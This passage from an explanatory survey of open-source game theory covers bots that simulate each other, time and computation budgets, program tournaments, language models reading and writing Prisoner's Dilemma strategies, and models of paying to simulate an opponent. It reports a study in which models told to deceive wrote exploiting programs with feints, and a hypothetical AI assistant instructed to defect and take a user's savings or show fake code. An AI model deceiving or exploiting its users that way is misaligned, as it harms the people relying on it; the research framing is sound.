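Without storage, the discounted payoff at ε = 0.01 is lower than the payoff of 1 that a player gets from DefectBot. A larger ε helps because it makes short computations more likely.

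Even ε-grounded FairBot can have an infinite average running time if the programs simulate each other inefficiently. Suppose each program contains its own interpreter, and interpreting a program makes it ten times slower. The second run in a chain then takes 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, the third 100,000, and so on. With Fortnow's δ, two copies would each get about 0.18 at ε = 0.01, but about 1.92 at ε = 0.3. A programming language that lets one program call another directly avoids the problem.

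### Running out of time

People who run such programs usually set a time limit, and the result can depend on what a program does when the limit expires. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which works like Howard's time-limited programs. It simulates the opponent for up to one second and defects if it has no answer by then.

The post's main aim was to avoid nested simulations. It proposed cooperating with any "nice" opponent, meaning one that will not exploit a program it predicts will cooperate. One way to test for niceness is to edit the opponent's source code so that every simulation of the tester returns C, then check whether the edited program can still defect. BudgetBot passes this test because the edit removes the slow simulation, so its timer never expires. In the real game, BudgetBot has to simulate the tester and may run out of time,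 in which case it defects even though the tester correctly classified it as nice.

According to the post, BudgetBot times out just as readily against ε-grounded FairBot, and how often depends on ε. Suppose one second is enough for 100 runs of ε-grounded FairBot. With ε = 0.01, the chain is still going after 100 runs about 37% of the time. BudgetBot then defects, which lowers both players' average payoff from 2 to about 1.6. With ε = 0.1, the chain lasts that long fewer than 3 times in 100,000. The time limit should therefore allow for several times 1/ε runs.

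Two BudgetBots always defect against each other, since neither ever cooperates outright and both timers expire. Defaulting to cooperation would fix this, but a player could then submit a program that waits two seconds and defects. BudgetBot would time out and cooperate, giving the other player a payoff of 3.

A commenter on the post proposed giving each program a budget of computation steps, or "gas". A program could pass part of its budget to any program it simulates, and that program could do the same, so the whole tree of simulations would stay within the original budget.

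This guarantees that every program halts, but it leaves open what a program should do when its budget runs out. If the last program in the chain defects, so does every program that copies it. If it cooperates, a program can tell from its budget whether it is playing the real game. A player could then submit a program that defects when it holds the full budget and cooperates when it holds less. An opponent that simulates this program on a smaller budget would see it cooperate, cooperate in return, and get 0. The full budget acts like a known last round in a repeated game. If the budget is drawn at random, a program can no longer use it to tell whether the game is real, and Cooper and colleagues in effect do this with their random steps.

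### Tournaments between submitted programs

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, on the forum LessWrong, reports an open tournament with 21 entries. The top three programs scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the other player's source code and chose at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate. Because the margins were small and play was random, a rerun could easily have produced a different order. Still, the more intricate programs did not gain enough from reading their opponents' code to beat these three.

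In another contest, with repeated play, one entrant used a time limit to detect simulation. Its program ran the opponent against a program designed to make simulations time out. An opponent that still answered in time was not simulating anyone, and the entrant's program looked for ways to exploit it. Running time can therefore reveal that an opponent does not simulate, even when its actions don't show it. The method gained little, because only three entries did not simulate.

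The tournament that Filan entered, on the prediction-market site Manifold, let people submit up to three programs and bet on which would win. He realised afterwards that the best plan was to bet on one program and submit helpers that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else. The tournament had a hard time limit, and neither Filan nor the LessWrong report describes a penalty that grows with running time, so the results do not show whether players would drop their checks to save time.

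### Programs written by language models

Another way to predict an opponent is to have a language model read its source code, without running it or proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best one, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was a meaningless string.

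Predictions roughly this accurate could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose Row's program cooperates if it predicts that Column's program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. If the prediction is right with probability a, Column gets 2a on average by cooperating and 3 − 2a by defecting, so cooperating is better when a is above ¾. At 85% accuracy, Column gets 1.7 by cooperating and 1.3 by defecting.

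However, the test was easier than a real program game, because the strategies were not written to mislead a reader and the models only had to predict play against an unconditional cooperator. The models did significantly worse on programs that randomise, such as ε-grounded FairBot.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the language model Kimi K2 write programs for both players. In each of a match's ten stages, each player described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program, which played ten rounds of the base game. Before writing the next program, each player could read the opponent's previous one. The researchers told some players to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

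The programs of players told not to deceive relied most on defences against exploitation and were the main ones to imitate their opponents directly. The programs of players told to deceive tried most often to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints. But these players did not score much better than their opponents, either in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

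The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and nothing was deducted for running time, so players had no reason to leave out a slow check. They could also rewrite their programs after every stage, so they could retaliate even if their programs never read each other. Cooperation in these matches is therefore weak evidence that players would cooperate in a one-shot game in which computation has a price.

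## Paying once to simulate the other player (2004 to 2025)

The language models in those matches could read an opponent's program for free. Economists had already studied players who must pay to see what an opponent has done. The basic result comes from *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004), which appeared in the same issue of *Games and Economic Behavior* as Tennenholtz's article.

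### Paying to see a commitment

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before replying. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a small game in which the leader gains from this. Column leads, Row follows, and Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
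| Row plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players move at once, Column plays L, which gives Column one unit more than R whatever Row does. Row's best response is D, and the payoffs are (2, 1). If Row sees Column's move before choosing, Column does better with R, because Row then plays U and Column gets 2. Being able to commit therefore gains Column one unit.

Now suppose Row has to pay a price c to see Column's move. If each player settles on a single course of action, Column's commitment becomes worthless at any positive price:

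1. Suppose Column always plays R. In equilibrium Row expects this, so Row can play U without looking and save c.
2. Since Row does not look, Column can switch to L and get 3 instead of 2.
3. Row expects L and plays D, so the payoffs are (2, 1) again.

Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, report that Várdy proved this for two-player games with finitely many actions. He also showed that commitment regains its value if the players may randomise and the price is low enough. In the game above, Column plays L with probability c/2 and R otherwise, while Row looks half the time and otherwise plays U. Neither player can then do better:

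- Column gets 2 from R whether or not Row looks. L gives 3 if Row does not look and 1 if Row does, which also averages 2.
- Row gets 1 − c/2 by playing U without looking. A look brings 1 when Column has played R and 2 when Column has played L, minus the price, which again comes to 1 − c/2.

Column gets the full 2 at any price up to 2/3. Above that, Row would rather play D without checking. Row has a reason to check because Column occasionally plays L, much as the CooperateBots in Garrabrant's mixture give PrudentBot a reason to check.

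Randomising does not always help the leader. Morgan and Várdy study contests, in which two rivals spend effort to win a prize, such as a favourable law. The leader in their model has a single best level of effort and always does worse by mixing it with others. The follower can therefore predict the effort and never pays to see it, so the leader gains nothing from moving first if there is any positive price for seeing the effort.

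The result changes if the follower can pay to see what the leader's effort achieved. A long jumper's distance depends partly on luck, so a rival learns something from it even if the jumper's effort was predictable. In such a tournament, moving first keeps its full value if the price of looking is low enough. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment can also regain its value in many standard games if players occasionally choose worse actions by mistake.

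### The trust game

Kovařík and colleagues apply the same idea to programs. One player, the simulator, may pay c to run the other player's program, learn which action it will take, and play a best reply. They describe this as a program game in which only one program can read the other, and must pay to do so. The simulated player's program cannot tell whether it is in a simulation.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000 in profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, it takes all $150,000. Alice can also walk out, or pay a programmer to simulate the assistant first. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

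| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. Bobble would defect if she trusted it, and trusting is no better for her than walking out if Bobble defects at least 20% of the time.

At a price of 7, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts Bobble blindly with probability 1/6. Each player is indifferent between the two actions they mix:

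- Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whatever Alice does. If it defects, it gets 150 when Alice trusts blindly and 0 when she simulates, for an average of 150 × 1/6 = 25.
- Alice gets 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 by trusting blindly. If she simulates, she gets 25 in the 93% of cases where Bobble cooperates, and always pays 7, so she also averages 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25.

Alice therefore gains 16.25 and Bobble 25, compared with nothing if she walks out. Alice's gain is 8.75 less than the 25 she would get if cooperation were certain and there were no fee. On average, she spends 5.83 of this on simulations and loses the other 2.92 because Bobble sometimes defects.

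The same calculation works for other prices c. Let q be the probability that Bobble defects. Blind trust gives Alice 25 − 125q, and simulating gives her 25 − 25q − c. These are equal when q = c/100, which gives Alice 25 − 1.25c. This falls to 0 at a price of 20, and at any higher price she would rather walk out.

| Price | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
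| 1 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | At least 20% | Never | 0 | 0 |

### Why a lower price does not mean more simulation

Alice simulates equally often at prices of 1 and 15. Her probability of simulating has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs do not depend on the price. Compared with cooperating, defecting gains Bobble 125 when Alice trusts without simulating and loses it 25 when she simulates. She therefore has to simulate with probability 125 / (125 + 25) = 5/6.

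Bobble's probability of defecting, by contrast, has to keep Alice indifferent, so it rises in proportion to the price. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has this pattern. The set of equilibria can change abruptly only at finitely many prices, called breakpoints. Between two breakpoints, an equilibrium can be maintained as the price changes by keeping the simulator's probabilities fixed and changing the simulated player's linearly.

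The simulated player therefore usually gains nothing from a small change in the price. Bobble gets 25 at any positive price below 20, so once the price is in that range, it has no reason to make its assistant easier to analyse. Alice would get all the savings.

The price also determines how much a simulation has to tell the simulator. The value of information is the difference between what the simulator would get, before paying, by learning the other player's action and what the simulator can get without learning it:

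V = Σ over b of π₂(b) × ( max over a of u₁(a, b) ) − max over a of ( Σ over b of π₂(b) × u₁(a, b) ),

where π₂(b) is the probability that the simulated player chooses action b, a is one of the simulator's actions, and u₁ is the simulator's payoff. At a price of 7, Alice would average 23.25 with the information and 16.25 without it, so V is 7.

V equals the price in any equilibrium where the simulator simulates only some of the time, because the simulator would always simulate if V were higher and never simulate if V were lower.

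### Old equilibria return as the price rises

An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when simulation is possible if and only if the price is at least V for that equilibrium. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players average 0. A player who simulates the other would win every time and get 1, so V is 1. This equilibrium therefore remains only when simulation costs at least 1.

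In the trust game, the equilibria in which Alice walks out return gradually as the price of simulation rises. In these equilibria, Bobble defects with some probability q of at least 20%. A simulation would find a cooperator with probability 1 − q, so V is 25(1 − q). At a price of 7, Alice walks out without simulating if Bobble defects at least 72% of the time. At a price of 20, every equilibrium of the original game has returned.

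If Bobble always defects, V is 0, because Alice already knows what a simulation would show. Mutual distrust is therefore an equilibrium at every price, including 0. A low price for simulation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The number of breakpoints can be very large. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two friends want to meet in Paris and each choose one of n cafés. They can randomise over any selection of the cafés, and each selection gives an equilibrium with its own V, so there can be at least 2ⁿ breakpoints.

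### Who gains from cheap simulation

The trust game belongs to a class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games, in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. They prove that if the price of simulation is low enough, every such game has an equilibrium with simulation that gives both players more than any equilibrium of the original game. The theorem assumes that when the simulator has several equally good replies, the choice between them does not affect the other player's payoff.

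In the proof, the simulated player mostly plays its best commitment and sometimes deviates. The probability of deviating is proportional to the price, so the players' payoffs approach those from a full commitment as the price falls toward zero.

Sometimes the simulated player does not need to deviate at all. In one variant of the trust game, there are two ways to cooperate, and each player loses 999 if they choose different ones. Bobble can toss a coin to choose between the two. Alice cannot predict the result, so she simulates him every time to find out which one he chose, and Bobble cannot profit by defecting. Alice gets 25 − c and Bobble gets 25. This works for any price c up to 25, and Bobble never steals any money.

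Outside generalised trust games, cheap simulation can help just one of the players, or neither:

- **Only the simulator gains** in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 otherwise. Without simulation, the simulator averages −0.8. With it, the simulator always wins and gets 1 − c, and the other player goes from 0.8 to −1.
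- **Only the simulated player gains** in the game with L and R above. Row gets 2 in the original equilibrium but only 1 − c/2 in the one where Row sometimes looks, while Column's payoff rises from 1 to 2. Row would be better off if Column knew that looking was impossible.
- **Neither player gains** if the simulated player has to keep a secret. Two people start a business that is worth 100 to each. One puts the profits in an account with a four-letter password, which the other could steal by guessing it. A wrong guess leads to prison, a payoff of −999, so without simulation the partner never tries. A partner who can simulate the choice of password can get 200 by stealing, and the password's owner would lose 10. Expecting this, the owner refuses to start the business.

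In the password game, V is 200 − 100 = 100, so the business becomes safe again once a simulation costs at least 100. Both players therefore prefer a high price.

Both players can even prefer an intermediate price for simulation. Kovařík and colleagues combine the password game with a guessing game in which Alice wins 150 if she simulates Bob and otherwise almost always loses 150 to him. Bob chooses which game to play, and either player can walk out. If simulation is impossible, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out. If simulation is free, Alice would win the guessing game and steal the password in the password game, so Bob walks out.

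At a price of 101, simulating is worthwhile for Alice only because Bob might choose the guessing game. She simulates a quarter of the time, and Bob nearly always chooses the business. The paper gives the probability q that he chooses the guessing game as 1 in 400, but Alice's indifference condition, 100 + 200q = 101, gives 1 in 200. Alice gets almost 99 and Bob gets 75. By the same condition, this kind of equilibrium exists at prices from 100 to 180.

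Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard in general to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one. But when the price of simulating is low and no two payoffs in the table are the same, all the equilibria are easy to find, and each player uses at most two actions in any of them.

### What the simulator cannot do

In this model, simulation does not change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. After simulating Column, Row plays a best reply, which is always to defect. V is therefore 0, so Row never pays for a simulation, and both players defect.

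FairBot gets around this by promising to cooperate with a cooperator. Kovařík and colleagues rule out such promises in their model, along with committed punishments, such as a threat to walk out on a player who cooperates, but less generously than they could. They acknowledge that these exclusions limit the applicability of their results.

The model also lets only one player simulate, which avoids the endless regress. It assumes that simulations are perfectly accurate and that the simulated program is the one that will play. In practice, Bobble could give Alice fake source code or change the program after she has examined it.

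### When the simulated program tosses its own coin

In the 2023 model, the simulator learns the outcome of any random choices the simulated program makes. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who can learn only the probabilities, which makes simulation much less useful.

Their trust game has slightly different payoffs. Alice and Bob get 20 each if she trusts him and his robot cooperates. If the robot defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Alice can pay 2 to simulate the robot and learn the probability r that it will cooperate.

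1. Trusting the robot is worth 20r − 100(1 − r) = 120r − 100 to Alice. She trusts it after a simulation if r is at least 5/6. By then she has already paid for the simulation, so the price does not affect her decision.
2. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a robot with r above 5/6. A robot that cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time still earns Alice's trust if she simulates it, and it makes more money for him.
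3. At r = 5/6, trust is worth exactly 0 to Alice, so she can never recover the price of a simulation.
4. Alice does not simulate, Bob's robot would defect against blind trust, and she walks out.

This happens at any positive price. If a simulation revealed the robot's actual choice, Alice would gain 17.6 and Bob would gain 20 at the same price. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning only the probabilities does not help both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. The trust game is effectively such a game, because the robot's choice matters only if Alice trusts it.

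Low prices also no longer remove equilibria of the original game, all of which survive at any positive price. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, simulating a robot that picks each action with probability 1/3 reveals only those probabilities. Alice already expects them in equilibrium, so she has no reason to pay for the simulation.

Simulation can still help if Alice has a middle option. Suppose she can trust Bob partially. Each of them then gets 10 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, she loses 25 and he gains 25. The robot cannot tell partial trust from full trust. Alice now prefers full trust only if r is at least 15/17, or about 88%. Bob wants full trust, so he has to leave her some profit.

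At a price of 2, the following is an equilibrium:

- Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time, and otherwise a robot that always defects.
- Alice simulates about 31% of the time. She then trusts the 88% robot fully and walks out on the other one. The rest of the time, she trusts Bob partially without simulating.

Alice gets about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Bob submits the defecting robot with probability c/25, so Alice's payoff falls as the price c rises and reaches 0 at a price of about 4.8. In the game without partial trust, she would still profit at prices up to about 16.7 if she had a perfect prediction.

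Learning less about the other player can also help. In the password game, a program can draw its password at random, and a simulation that shows only the probabilities does not reveal which password it drew. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct a game in which such a simulation helps both players but a perfect prediction does not.

They treat the price as fixed but note that Bob may be able to influence it. He could make his robot easy to analyse, or obscure how it works. He could also pay Alice to simulate it, but they doubt this would bring the price to 0, because she would be tempted to do a careless job and keep part of the money.

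### Simulations that nobody can skip

A simulator is tempted to save the price because it can choose whether to simulate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) instead makes simulation part of the rules. Both players watch a simulation of their own game before they act. The simulated players may have watched a simulation too, and so on, with each further simulation taking place with a fixed probability p. No player can tell whether their game is real. The whole setup is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, and a folk theorem holds for it.

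The model puts no price on simulation, but one can be added. As with Cooper and colleagues' programs, grim trigger sustains mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the game lasts at least two rounds on average, which here means p is at least ½. At p = ½, there is one simulation on average. If each player had to pay c for every simulation, both would get 2 − c, which is more than they would get from defecting without simulations if c is below 1. Neither player can avoid the charge, so it gives them no reason to change how they play. If players could avoid the charge by not watching, each would want to, because in equilibrium every simulation shows the cooperation they already expect.
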